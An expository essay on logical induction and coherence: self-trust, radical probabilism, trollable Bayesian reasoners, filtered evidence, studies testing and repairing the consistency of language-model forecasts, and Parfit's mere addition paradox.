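An inductor may expect the price of a sentence to change, but not to rise or fall on average. Suppose a sentence φ costs 30 cents today, but the inductor expects it to cost 50 cents on day f(n). A trader buys a share of φ for 30 cents and sells, for 50 cents, a promise to pay whatever φ costs on day f(n). On that day, the trader sells the share and uses the proceeds to keep the promise, so it is 20 cents ahead whatever the price is. A trader could repeat this on later sentences, so a logical inductor can't keep making such predictions.

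Self-trust is a stronger property. Garrabrant and colleagues summarise it roughly as

P<sub>now</sub>(φ | P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where "≳" means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". Suppose an inductor gives φ a probability of 20% today. If you ask it how likely φ would be if its later price were above 0.95, it will answer at least about 95%.

The exact theorem replaces the condition "the later price is above p" with a number I<sub>n</sub>. This number is 0 if P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) is at most p<sub>n</sub>, 1 if it is above p<sub>n</sub> by more than a small margin, and somewhere in between if it falls within the margin. With 1(φ<sub>n</sub>) standing for 1 if φ<sub>n</sub> is true and 0 if it is false, the theorem is

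E<sub>n</sub>("1(φ<sub>n</sub>) × I<sub>n</sub>") ≳ p<sub>n</sub> × E<sub>n</sub>("I<sub>n</sub>").

The gradual threshold is necessary because of self-referential sentences. Let φ be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 0.50". If that price is 0.50 or more, φ is false, so the inductor's probability for φ today, conditional on such a price, should be close to 0%, not 50%. This probability is correct even though it differs from the later price, so a theorem with a sharp threshold would be false.

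A logical inductor that trusts its prices on later days does not necessarily trust its limit prices. *Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant 2016) describes an inductor with an extra instruction to set all its prices to 0 permanently if it finds a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, the inductor never carries out this instruction, but its estimates still allow for the possibility. Suppose its limit price for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" is 0.90. The price of an obvious tautology approaches 1, but the inductor's estimate of the tautology's limit price approaches only 0.90. By its own estimates, then, its limit prices are worse than its current ones. Garrabrant asked whether some other inductor avoids this. A reply proposed a construction, but its author then found an error in the proof.

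### Trust that proofs cannot provide

A proof system can't justify this kind of confidence in its own proofs. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ is true" only if it also proves φ. Gödel's result about consistency is the special case where φ is "0 = 1". The quoted sentence is then equivalent to the consistency of Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1.

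A logical inductor can defer to its later price for a sentence even when its current price is low. This deference avoids the paradoxes because it comes in degrees, uses a gradual threshold and allows small errors. It does not supply the missing proof of consistency, and the inductor still assigns a probability below 1 to the consistency of Peano arithmetic.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* discusses an earlier attempt to let a system assign probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, and warns that the attempt did not resolve the "Löbian obstacle". This obstacle is the difficulty a system relying on proofs has in trusting a successor that relies on the same kind of proofs. The self-trust theorem doesn't fully resolve the obstacle either, because the theorem holds only in the limit, while a decision to trust a successor has to be right when it is made.

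### Changing one's mind without new evidence

In the standard Bayesian account, a reasoner changes its beliefs in response to observations, by conditioning. When it observes E, it replaces its old probability for each claim H with its old conditional probability Pr(H | E). A logical inductor's probabilities can change because it receives a new theorem, but they can also change because it has calculated for longer, in which case there may be no new observation to condition on.

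The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended such changes on other grounds, in a view that he called radical probabilism. Bradley (2005), in *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, explains that it rejects the idea of an ideal, unbiased starting point, and also the idea that only learning a certainty can justify a change of belief. In a 2020 talk, Demski argued that logical induction leads to more or less the same view. There is a Dutch book argument for conditioning, but it makes two assumptions that Jeffrey wanted to relax:

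1. Some proposition that the reasoner now knows for certain captures everything they have learned.
2. The reasoner knew beforehand how they would respond to each proposition they might learn.

Dropping only the first assumption leads to Jeffrey conditioning. Suppose you see a piece of cloth by candlelight and come to think it is green with probability 80%, but you are not certain of any statement that explains why. You already thought it would sell tomorrow with probability 70% if it was green and 20% otherwise. If these conditional probabilities stay the same, a requirement called rigidity, the new probability of a sale is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 60%. If you had become certain of the colour, this would be ordinary conditioning.

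Without the second assumption, almost any single change is allowed, except raising a probability from zero. Demski gives "I've thought about it more and I've changed my mind" as an example of a legitimate explanation. You can't plan your reaction to a long proof you haven't worked through, and a bookmaker who knows no more than you do can't profit from a reaction neither of you can predict.

A reasoner still can't change its mind back and forth forever, for the same reason that a logical inductor's prices have to converge. It also can't expect its probability to drift in a known direction. Huttegger (2017), in *Radical Probabilism*, describes how Bas van Fraassen and Brian Skyrms turned this second constraint into general principles for when a change of belief is consistent, even if no proposition expresses what the reasoner has learned. The corresponding property of logical inductors is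 called no expected net update.

Logical induction also drops Jeffrey's assumption that beliefs obey the laws of probability at every moment. An inductor's prices obey those laws exactly only in the limit, and approximately before then. Unlike Jeffrey's account, logical induction includes a definite procedure for changing beliefs.

### Objections to radical probabilism

At Demski's talk, Phil Hazelden asked what happens if someone else can predict your changes of mind and you cannot. Demski agreed that this person could take your money, but pointed out that anyone who knows more than you can do that. A proper Dutch book argument has to work for a bookmaker who knows no more than you do. Logical induction instead allows bookmakers who know more than the reasoner, but requires them to use an efficient strategy and counts them as a threat only if their winnings have no limit.

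Although a program follows a rule, often the only way to find out what it will conclude is to run it. An inductor that could predict tomorrow's prices exactly would already have done tomorrow's computation. This answers another possible objection, that the theory is useless for designing a reasoner because a program's changes are predictable and the Dutch book argument therefore applies.

A Bayesian might also ask where the 80% for the green cloth comes from. Demski replies that Bayesians have the same problem, because their theory doesn't explain where observations come from either. The Bayesian could treat "I now think the cloth is 80% likely to be green" as the observation, so that every change of mind counts as conditioning. This is always possible, but then Bayes' rule no longer helps to find the new probabilities. A logical inductor searches for prices at which traders' orders nearly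 cancel out. There may be several such sets of prices, and you would have to know which one it chose before you could condition on it.

Demski gives another example of a change that Bayes' rule doesn't describe well, in which events keep surprising you and you lose confidence in your model although you have no better one. Ben Pace, who hosted the talk, suggested moving probability to the hypothesis "I do not have a good hypothesis here yet". Demski asked how this could work if that hypothesis makes no predictions. A comment on the transcript proposes letting it give every possible observation the same tiny probability, even if these don't add up to 1. This might work in practice, but it breaks the laws of probability that the Bayesian wanted to keep.

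Demski doesn't think people should stop using Bayes' rule. If you have worked out in advance how a piece of evidence should affect your beliefs, you should follow that plan, and it should be Bayesian or nearly so. Bradley similarly regards the various forms of conditioning as tools in an "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference.

### How true theorems can mislead a Bayesian

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a Bayesian who tries to avoid these problems by conditioning on each new theorem can be manipulated. It considers reasoners whose probabilities a program can compute, who respect "and", "or" and "not", and who never give a theorem probability zero. A "troll" who chooses which theorems to prove next can drive such a reasoner's probability for an unsettled claim as low or as high as the troll likes, without saying anything false.

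The simplest version of the argument in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* comes mainly from Garrabrant. Suppose a reasoner gives a claim x a probability of 50%. The troll finds a theorem t that the reasoner does not yet recognise as a theorem and considers only 50% likely if x is true.

1. The reasoner's probabilities are 25% for "x and t", 25% for "x and not t", and 50% for "not x".
2. The troll proves "x implies t". This is a theorem, because anything implies a theorem.
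3. The reasoner rules out "x and not t". The probability of x falls to 25/75, or 33%.

The odds on x have fallen from 1:1 to 1:2. After ten such steps they are at most 1:1,024. To raise the probability again, the troll looks for refutable statements that seem likely if x is false, and proves that each implies x.

The troll can always find a suitable theorem. If x made every theorem seem more than 50% likely to the reasoner and every refutable statement at most 50% likely, a program could use the reasoner's probabilities to tell all theorems from all refutable statements, which no program can do.

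The trick works because the troll proves "x implies t" without proving t. A proof of t would also rule out the cases in which x and t are both false. If t had seemed 50% likely whether or not x was true, the two remaining cases, "x and t" and "not x and t", would have started at 25% each, so the probability of x would return to 50%. But the troll can outweigh each such recovery by proving more implications.

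Something similar happens in real mathematics. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Learning this may reduce a person's confidence in the axiom.

The troll's strategy can be simple. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* describes a troll that goes through all the theorems of Peano arithmetic in turn and proves that x implies each of them. The probability of x then shrinks towards its original value multiplied by the probability, given x, that all the theorems are true. For any reasoner of this kind, that product is zero. Even a reasoner that has much more computing power than the troll and can see exactly what it is doing can't avoid this result.

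The troll represents a bad order in which to prove theorems, and the reasoner's own search might happen to follow such an order even if no one is trying to mislead it.

### A mathematician who resists trolls

*An Untrollable Mathematician* explains Sam Eisenstat's method for a Bayesian to avoid the problem. The method builds on Demski's 2012 algorithm. The reasoner imagines a sequence of sentences drawn one at a time at random from a fixed distribution that gives every sentence φ a positive probability μ(φ). The sequence skips any sentence that truth tables show to be inconsistent with earlier ones. When someone proves a theorem, the reasoner conditions on that sentence being the next in the sequence, instead of only on its truth.

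As long as x is unsettled, nature could announce either x or "not x" next, so the probability of x stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x). The probabilities also converge regardless of the order in which the theorems arrive, and the limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces.

These bounds are weak for most sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a lower bound of 1% or more. A troll may still be able to push the probability of any other sentence from almost 0 to almost 1 and back many times, though not forever. The reasoner also keeps assuming that the announcements are random, even when it becomes obvious that someone is choosing them. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* extends the method to rule out other inconsistencies, such as those between a list of theorems and the output of a trusted program.

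Logical inductors resist trolls because they don't rely on conditioning. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm works for any deductive process, including one that releases theorems in a misleading order. It uses only the theorems released so far, so a program gains nothing by looking at today's prices before choosing tomorrow's theorem. The price of x therefore converges whatever the troll does, and if the axioms neither prove nor disprove x, the limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

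The protection is again very slow. A trader who profits from the swings may be so far down the algorithm's list that the cap on its winnings has hundreds of digits. If no earlier trader exploits the swings, that cap alone would let a troll cause more of them than anyone could count. Unlike Eisenstat's method, logical induction does not guarantee that the limit price of an independent sentence is the same for every order of proofs.

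### Hearing only selected arguments

People face a similar problem when someone else chooses what they hear. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a "clever arguer" paid to persuade you to buy a closed box that might contain a diamond. The arguer may say only true things but can leave some out, and points to a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds.

Suppose there are ten independent signs, and each favours a diamond with probability 2/3 if there is a diamond and 1/3 if there isn't. You start at 50%, and the arguer mentions three favourable signs. If you treat them as a random sample, the odds of a diamond rise to 8:1, a probability of 89%. If you know that the arguer would have mentioned every favourable sign, the other seven must be unfavourable, and the odds fall to 1:16, a probability of about 6%.

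This correction requires knowing how many signs there are and how the arguer selects them. Hearing from the other side may not be enough. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news* describes two camps of sources that each report selected truths, where accepting either camp's story makes that camp's sources look reliable and the other's unreliable.

Philosophical arguments often have the same form as the troll's. A lecturer might show that a moral theory implies one implausible conclusion after another, without examining what its rivals imply. Even if every step is valid, the students should become less confident in the theory only if they have reason to think that its rivals would do better under the same treatment. In arithmetic, a proof of t would show that the consequence that seemed implausible was true, but philosophy has no accepted way to establish that. A person who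 reads alone may be misled without any troll, because they also select arguments, perhaps by following up the ones that already seem interesting.

### Does reflection lead to the truth?

The self-trust theorem seems to support relying on what you would believe after further reflection. If you knew what you would think after another thousand days of careful thought, it would usually be sensible to think it now. Your later opinion about a digit of π, for example, is better because you may have calculated the digit by then.

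Self-trust relates a reasoner's prices on one day to its own prices on a later day, so it doesn't require any such improvement. The two logical inductors whose prices for the consistency of Peano arithmetic approach 0.9 and 0.1 both satisfy the self-trust theorem, and neither expects its price to move towards the other's. An inductor that has become certain of a falsehood because of a false axiom trusts its later prices just as much.

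Expecting to hold a philosophical opinion after reflection is therefore weak support for it. Someone who gives a claim 70% probability today should expect to give it 70% on average later, whether the claim is true or false. Finding out what you would actually conclude could be informative, but only to the extent that reflection responds to the truth.

The theorem also covers only the prices that a particular program would compute. It gives an inductor no reason to trust tomorrow's output if a fault has altered the calculation, just as people have no reason to defer to beliefs that a drug will cause them to hold. Ordinary reflection is harder to classify. A philosopher who changes their mind after ten years of reading may have discovered something, or may have read the arguments in an unlucky order. Self-trust can't distinguish these cases because it assumes which future thoughts properly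 continue the present ones.

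## Language models tested for coherence without an answer key

A logical inductor with a false axiom can trust its own later beliefs and remain wrong forever. Researchers have to test whether coherence is correlated with accuracy in real reasoners, and language models are convenient subjects. A researcher can ask a model related questions in hundreds of separate conversations, then check the answers for contradictions without knowing which are right.

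Contradictory probabilities can't all be right. There is also good evidence that more coherent models tend to be more accurate, at least on questions whose answers later became known. But this doesn't mean that making a model coherent would make it accurate, and forcing a model's answers to agree has so far done little to improve their accuracy.

### Three forecasts that a bettor can beat

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B a probability of 0.4, and "A and B" a probability of 0.7. The last two probabilities can't both be right, because B is true whenever "A and B" is. A bettor who can trade at these prices sells a share in "A and B" for 70 cents, buys a share in B for 40 cents, and keeps the 30-cent difference.

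- If A and B are both true, the bettor collects a dollar on B, owes a dollar on "A and B", and keeps the 30 cents.
- If B is true and A is false, the bettor collects a dollar, owes nothing, and ends up with $1.30.
- If B is false, neither share pays, and the bettor keeps the 30 cents.

The sure profit proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. The right probabilities might be 0.8, 0.75 and 0.7, in which case the forecast for "A and B" was the only good one.

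Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned ten rules like this into tests in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They score each set of forecasts by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market maker whose prices move with every trade. A forecaster who gives a claim 50% and its negation 60% scores about 0.01, which they count as a failure. The three forecasts above score about 0.10. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this classical Dutch book test does not tolerate finite losses.

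Eight language models from 2024 answered questions from prediction markets and news articles, each question separately. Most models were given 500 sets of related questions for each check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the prediction-market sets and the "A and B" check on 24%.

Some recent models do much better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on problems that depend on an unknown fact. For example, a model might give a 50% chance that a news source is careful, and an 80% chance that the source's report is true if it is careful and 20% if it is careless. Those answers imply a 50% chance that the report is true (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2). If the model says 65% when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from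 such calculations by 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, the typical difference was equivalent to about 9 points near 50%.

Every problem had an exact answer, so Potash could check which of the conflicting figures was wrong. In Gemini 3.8 Flash's most contradictory cases, the direct answer was usually wrong, but for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro the figure calculated from parts was further off on average, so there is no general rule about which to keep.

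Larger contradictions went with larger errors in all seven models, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash points out that this is partly automatic, because if two answers to the same question are 30 points apart, their distances from the truth must add up to at least 30 points. But two answers that agree can both be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most coherent model, yet its average error was about four times its average contradiction. Some error was unavoidable because many of the problems described the odds only in words such as "usually".

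### Coherent models tend to forecast better

To compare coherence with accuracy, researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Paleka and colleagues found that less consistent models had worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.62 on the prediction-market questions and 0.49 on the news questions, and it rose to 0.85 and 0.66 with a second measure of inconsistency based on statistical sampling. The most informative single check tested whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equaled the probability of both. Its correlations were 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check was much less reliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the prediction-market questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where models that contradicted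 themselves more were, if anything, more accurate.

Better models may be better at everything, and the researchers accept that this explains part of the correlation. For comparison, they found that the models' error rates on a broad academic exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so consistency was a somewhat better guide to forecasting skill than exam results. But the sample was small and excluded forecasters that did worse than always saying 50%.

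In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) compared 15 models on 100 stock-date pairs. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and of every combination of ranges, 14 questions in all. They then computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. By this measure, our three forecasts yield 15 cents, because the bettor makes 30 cents on two one-dollar bets.

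The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by coherence or by accuracy gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so a hundredfold difference in coherence corresponded to a small difference in accuracy. Some of the models' training data may also have included the outcomes, which would affect their accuracy scores.

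Andrews and Sarkar also changed a model's coherence without telling it anything relevant about the stock. Adding the remark "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Asking all 14 questions in one query removed nearly all of its contradictions. Some useful information also reduced coherence, as the guaranteed profit rose when the researchers revealed the company's name and a headline about it.

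The correlation also depends on which forecasters are tested. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent, and one who says 50% to everything passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks. The models in these studies were ordinary products that nobody had trained to pass the tests. If a developer trained a model to pass them, it might learn a similar trick, and its coherence would no longer be strong evidence of its accuracy.

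### One hundred conjectures

Forecasts about unrelated events can be badly wrong without contradicting each other. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes. The model had to estimate its chance of resolving each conjecture and include only those with a chance of at least 50%. It then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 because a solution already existed or the statement was faulty or unclear.

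The model's predicted chances of resolving the other 87 averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but it resolved nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would have earned.

The model's ranking of the conjectures was more useful. In a random pair of one resolved and one unresolved conjecture, there is a 71% chance that the model had given the resolved one the higher figure, counting ties as half. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. This evidence is fairly weak because there were only nine successes, and several of them share a method of proof. The researchers also don't report how much effort the model spent on each problem, and extra effort on the conjectures it rated highest would have improved the ranking. The solutions have computer-checked proofs in Lean, some of which assume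 geometric results that Lean's library does not yet include.

These figures are the chances of resolving a conjecture, by either a proof or a counterexample, so a figure of 85% doesn't indicate whether the model thought the conjecture was true. The chance of success can differ greatly from the chance that the conjecture is true. Before November 2026, for example, a mathematician could have been almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true while expecting, with similar confidence, to fail to prove it.

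No consistency check would have exposed the model's overconfidence. Success on one conjecture has little logical bearing on success on another, so almost any list of 87 probabilities is coherent. The overconfidence became clear when the model attempted the conjectures, and the results can be used to correct later estimates. The model resolved about 18% of the conjectures to which it gave a 70% to 79% chance, so about 18% would be a better estimate the next time it gives a figure in that range. This correction is not possible for questions that nobody can settle, because there are no results to compare with the estimates.

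### Repairing the contradictions

Replacing a model's contradictory forecasts with the nearest coherent ones can make a correct forecast wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an election. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent pair is 45% for both. If the right figures were 50% and 40%, the change improves both forecasts. If they were 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it wrong.

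There is a guarantee, but it covers only the two forecasts together. Their combined squared error falls whatever happens in the election:

- from 0.61 to 0.605 if the candidate wins by 5% or more;
- from 0.61 to 0.505 if the candidate wins by between 1% and 5%;
- from 0.41 to 0.405 otherwise.

The argument for coherence that appeals to accuracy instead of money rests on the fact that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in total. The improvement may be tiny, however, and the alternative may still be a poor forecast.

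When Paleka and colleagues repaired GPT-4o-mini's forecasts, the model became more consistent on the checks they used for the repair, but it did not become reliably more consistent on other checks, or more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues ran a larger experiment on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. GPT-5.1 forecast the answers using web searches and wrote down its reasons. For each question, the researchers generated several logically related ones, such as its negation, and had GPT-5.1 forecast those too. They then trained a smaller model to read each group of forecasts and reasons and produce better forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy, penalised contradictions, and discouraged large departures from the original forecasts.

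| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten separate forecasts of each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, without GPT-5.1's reasons | −2.7% | −82% |

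(Negative figures are improvements. The last column covers groups of forecasts that should add up to 100%.)

The two methods that removed every contradiction had little effect on accuracy or reduced it. The trained model was just as accurate without the penalty for contradictions; the difference between 9.3% and 9.7% is well within chance. It lost most of its advantage without access to the reasons. It did almost as well, improving by 8.9%, when given ten attempts at the same question instead of the related questions.

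The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from weighing more evidence and reasoning. A careful reasoner may use a contradiction to decide what to recheck, but must still find out which belief is mistaken. Yuan and colleagues point out that coherent forecasts have a separate use, because it is hard to base a decision on conflicting figures.

### Labels that fit together

A different line of research does use coherence to make models more accurate, but with a broader idea of what coherence is. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, wanted to train a model to judge claims without telling it which claims are true. They started with a model that had only learned to predict text. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives random labels of "true" or "false" to a few claims, usually eight, then labels more claims one at a time and revises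 earlier labels as it goes. It looks for a set of labels with two properties:

- The model can predict each label from all the others.
- The labels break no simple logical rule, such as that two different answers to the same problem can't both be correct.

The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had produced. It reached 77.0% accuracy on solutions to school mathematics problems, compared with 78.1% for a model trained on the correct labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. It scored 68.0% at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on people's choices.

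Logical consistency contributed only a small part of this result. An earlier method searches inside a model for a signal that gives opposite values to a claim and its negation, but does not require labels to predict one another. It scored 67%, 63% and 53% on the same three tasks. Wen and colleagues believe that mutual predictability matters most, and that the logical rules mainly prevent useless solutions, such as labelling everything "true".

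Predictability depends on what the model has already learned. The researchers showed this with pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about good poems singled out the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods succeed when the model's earlier training is a good approximation to the process that generates the right answers. The model can produce labels without a teacher only because it has already learned a great deal from human writing.

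A bias in a model's training texts can go undetected by every coherence check. Suppose the texts exaggerate the risk of flooding in some town, so the model gives a flood this year a probability of 30% when the right figure is 10%. It also gives "no flood" 70%, a power cut 60% if there is a flood, and "a flood and a power cut" 18%. These figures are coherent, because 30% and 70% add up to 100%, and 60% of 30% is 18%. Comparing the model's answers only with one another can't reveal the error, and asking several models won't help if they all learned from the same texts.

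Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found something similar in practice. They used public statements with two unrelated sets of labels: fact-checkers' ratings of accuracy and labels for political leaning. When they asked which statements were factually correct, all but one type of method produced labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. They tested a method related to Wen and colleagues' that takes less compute, so the result may not carry over exactly. But the difficulty is general, because labels that sort statements by politics can be as consistent with one another as labels that sort them by truth.

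In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with liberal and conservative claims about how society ought to be. A good method would give confident judgments on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the political claims. Every method that used no correct labels for the task was about as confident on the political claims as on the mathematics.

Coherence is also compatible with many sets of values. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies Wen and colleagues' method to personas with differing values, including some based on survey answers from different countries. On every dataset, a model that had seen labels chosen for coherence predicted a persona's answers as well as one that had seen the persona's real answers. The results varied by country, with large gains for Turkey and Jordan, no significant gain for Nigeria or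 Russia, and a loss for Brazil. The method is useful for making a model represent many points of view, but it can't determine which of two conflicting sets of values is better, because it can make either one coherent.

### Changes of mind that you can predict

Coherence also applies to how beliefs change over time. A logical inductor learns not to expect its probabilities to rise or fall on average. Bayesian reasoners have the same property, called the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used it to test whether language models reason with an open mind.

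He and colleagues recorded a model's probability for a claim before and after some reasoning, and calculated how well the first probability predicted the change. The Martingale Score is the slope of this relationship. With a score of 0.10, if a model starts at 80% on one question and 30% on another, its change on the first will on average be 5 points higher than on the second. A positive score therefore means the model tends to move further towards the side it already favoured, which they call belief entrenchment. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and judged how confident it sounded at each step.

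The tests covered six models, three sets of instructions and three kinds of question: forecasts, whether a conference would accept a scientific paper, and posts from ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion, often about values, and invite others to argue against it. When models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 entrenchment scores were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for ChangeMyView. Entrenchment was worse on ChangeMyView than on forecasts for every model and every set of instructions. Telling the models to think critically reduced it for forecasts but not for the other two kinds of question.

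He and colleagues found that stronger entrenchment went with worse Brier scores on forecasts. At an entrenchment score of about 0.04, the forecasts were typically worse than always saying 50%. They did not establish such a link for the papers, perhaps because decisions about papers are unreliable. ChangeMyView has no agreed answers, so it is only an assumption that entrenchment makes a model's opinions there less accurate.

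The score has another possible explanation. Suppose a model's first answers are too cautious, so that it says 60% when its evidence supports 80%. Good reasoning would then push its probabilities away from 50% and produce a positive score. With forecasts, we can use the outcomes to check whether the early answers were too cautious or the later ones too confident, but we can't do this with moral questions.

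A low score doesn't prove good reasoning either. A model that never changes its mind gets a perfect score of zero, because there are no changes to predict. If such a model is certain of one side of a moral question, gives the other side no chance, and accepts everything that follows from its view, it will pass the betting tests as well.

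## A paradox in population ethics

Population ethics studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Derek Parfit published its best-known puzzle, the mere addition paradox, in 1984. It consists of four claims that many people find attractive but that can't all be true. The logic is simple, and no calculation or observation settles which claim is false, so the paradox is a good case for asking what logical induction can offer philosophy.

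### Four attractive claims

Suppose we can measure how well a life goes. A wonderful life scores 100, a life barely worth living scores 1, and a life worse than no life at all scores below 0. Compare three populations:

| Population | Who exists | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | The same 10 billion at 100, plus 990 billion others at 1 | 1,990 billion | 1.99 |
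| Z | 1,000 billion people at 3 | 3,000 billion | 3 |

The extra people in A+ live on a distant planet and have no effect on the first 10 billion. The four claims are:

1. Mere Addition: A+ is not worse than A. Everyone in A is still there and just as happy, and the others have lives worth living.
2. Levelling: Z is better than A+. Its total and average welfare are both higher, and everyone has an equal share.
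3. Quality: Z is worse than A. Nobody in Z has a life much better than one barely worth living. (Parfit gave the name "Repugnant Conclusion" to the view that a large enough population of this kind would be better than one like A.)
4. Transitivity: if one population is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third.

By Quality, A is better than Z, and by Levelling, Z is better than A+. By transitivity, A is then better than A+, which contradicts Mere Addition.

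A coherent reasoner therefore can't give each of the four claims a probability of 0.90. The four probabilities must add up to the expected number of true claims, which is at most 3 because at most three of the claims are true, but four times 0.90 is 3.60. A trader could sell one share in each claim for a total of 3.60 dollars and would never owe more than 3 dollars.

The smallest correction lowers each probability to 0.75. This is coherent, but it describes someone who is sure that exactly one claim is false and has no idea which. Most people who think about the paradox for long end up with a more definite view. Here are two:

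| Claim | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Mere Addition | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Levelling | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Quality | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Transitivity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sum | 2.98 | 2.99 |

Ruth is roughly a total utilitarian, so she ranks populations by total welfare and accepts that Z is better than A. Paul could be an average utilitarian, who would consider A+ much worse than A because it cuts average welfare from 100 to 1.99. Both positions are coherent. A few philosophers hold a third coherent position, that "better than" is not transitive.

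Parfit reached Z by many small steps, each of which makes the best-off people only slightly worse off. This makes Levelling more convincing, since in the short version the first 10 billion people fall from 100 to 3. With 20 steps, there are 20 claims like Mere Addition, 20 like Levelling, and the other two. A coherent reasoner could give each of these 42 claims a probability of 41/42, or about 98%, which seems to make the paradox less troubling. But the 20 addition claims are so alike that a reason to doubt one is usually a reason to doubt them all, and the same is true of the levelling claims. If the claims in each group are either all true or all false, there are in effect four claims again, and their probabilities can add up to at most 3.

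A logical inductor that received only theorems of logic would learn that the four claims conflict, and its prices for them would eventually add up to at most 3. It could end up with Ruth's prices or Paul's. An extra trader, like the one that held the price of Con near 0.9, can hold the prices of the four claims near any coherent set of prices that gives some probability to every combination of them that logic allows.

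### What would settle the bets?

To go further than this, an inductor needs some source of feedback on ethics. It also needs the four claims in a formal language, because Garrabrant and colleagues define prices for the sentences of a given formal language, and translating the claims into one takes philosophical judgement. Somebody might accept Mere Addition because A+ is worse for nobody, and Quality because Z contains nothing as good as a life in A. These reasons use "worse" in two senses. If we use a different symbol for each sense, the contradiction disappears, and we then have to ask which sense matters when we choose between populations.

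Suppose we have agreed on a translation. The obvious deductive process would start from some ethical axioms and output what follows from them. If the axiom is that more total welfare is always better, the price of Quality goes to 0 and the other three go to 1. If the axiom is that higher average welfare is always better, the price of Mere Addition goes to 0 instead. As in arithmetic, the prices only predict what follows from the axioms. Ruth and Paul would each choose the axiom that suits them.

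Formal arguments still have some value here. Before Parfit, a person could believe all four claims without noticing a problem. The proof shows that the claims are inconsistent, so Ruth and Paul must each reject at least one.

A second possibility is to let experts settle the bets. The process could release a claim once 90% of specialists in population ethics accept it. The prices would then predict what specialists will agree on. This would be useful if the claims they agree on tend to be true, but the inductor cannot check whether they are.

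Experts also change their minds, but a deductive process can never withdraw a sentence. Suppose they accept Quality in 2040 and reject it in 2070, so the process releases both Quality and its negation. No world makes both true, so from then on there are no plausible worlds in which to count a trader's winnings. A trader can win only a limited amount before 2070, so every market meets the logical induction criterion, including one that prices "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents.

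We can avoid this by putting dates in the sentences, as in "90% of specialists accept Quality in 2040". Later surveys don't contradict such a claim, and an inductor could learn to predict surveys well. But the price of Quality itself would have no connection to the surveys unless we added an axiom linking them. Such an axiom would state how far to trust the experts, which is what we wanted to find out.

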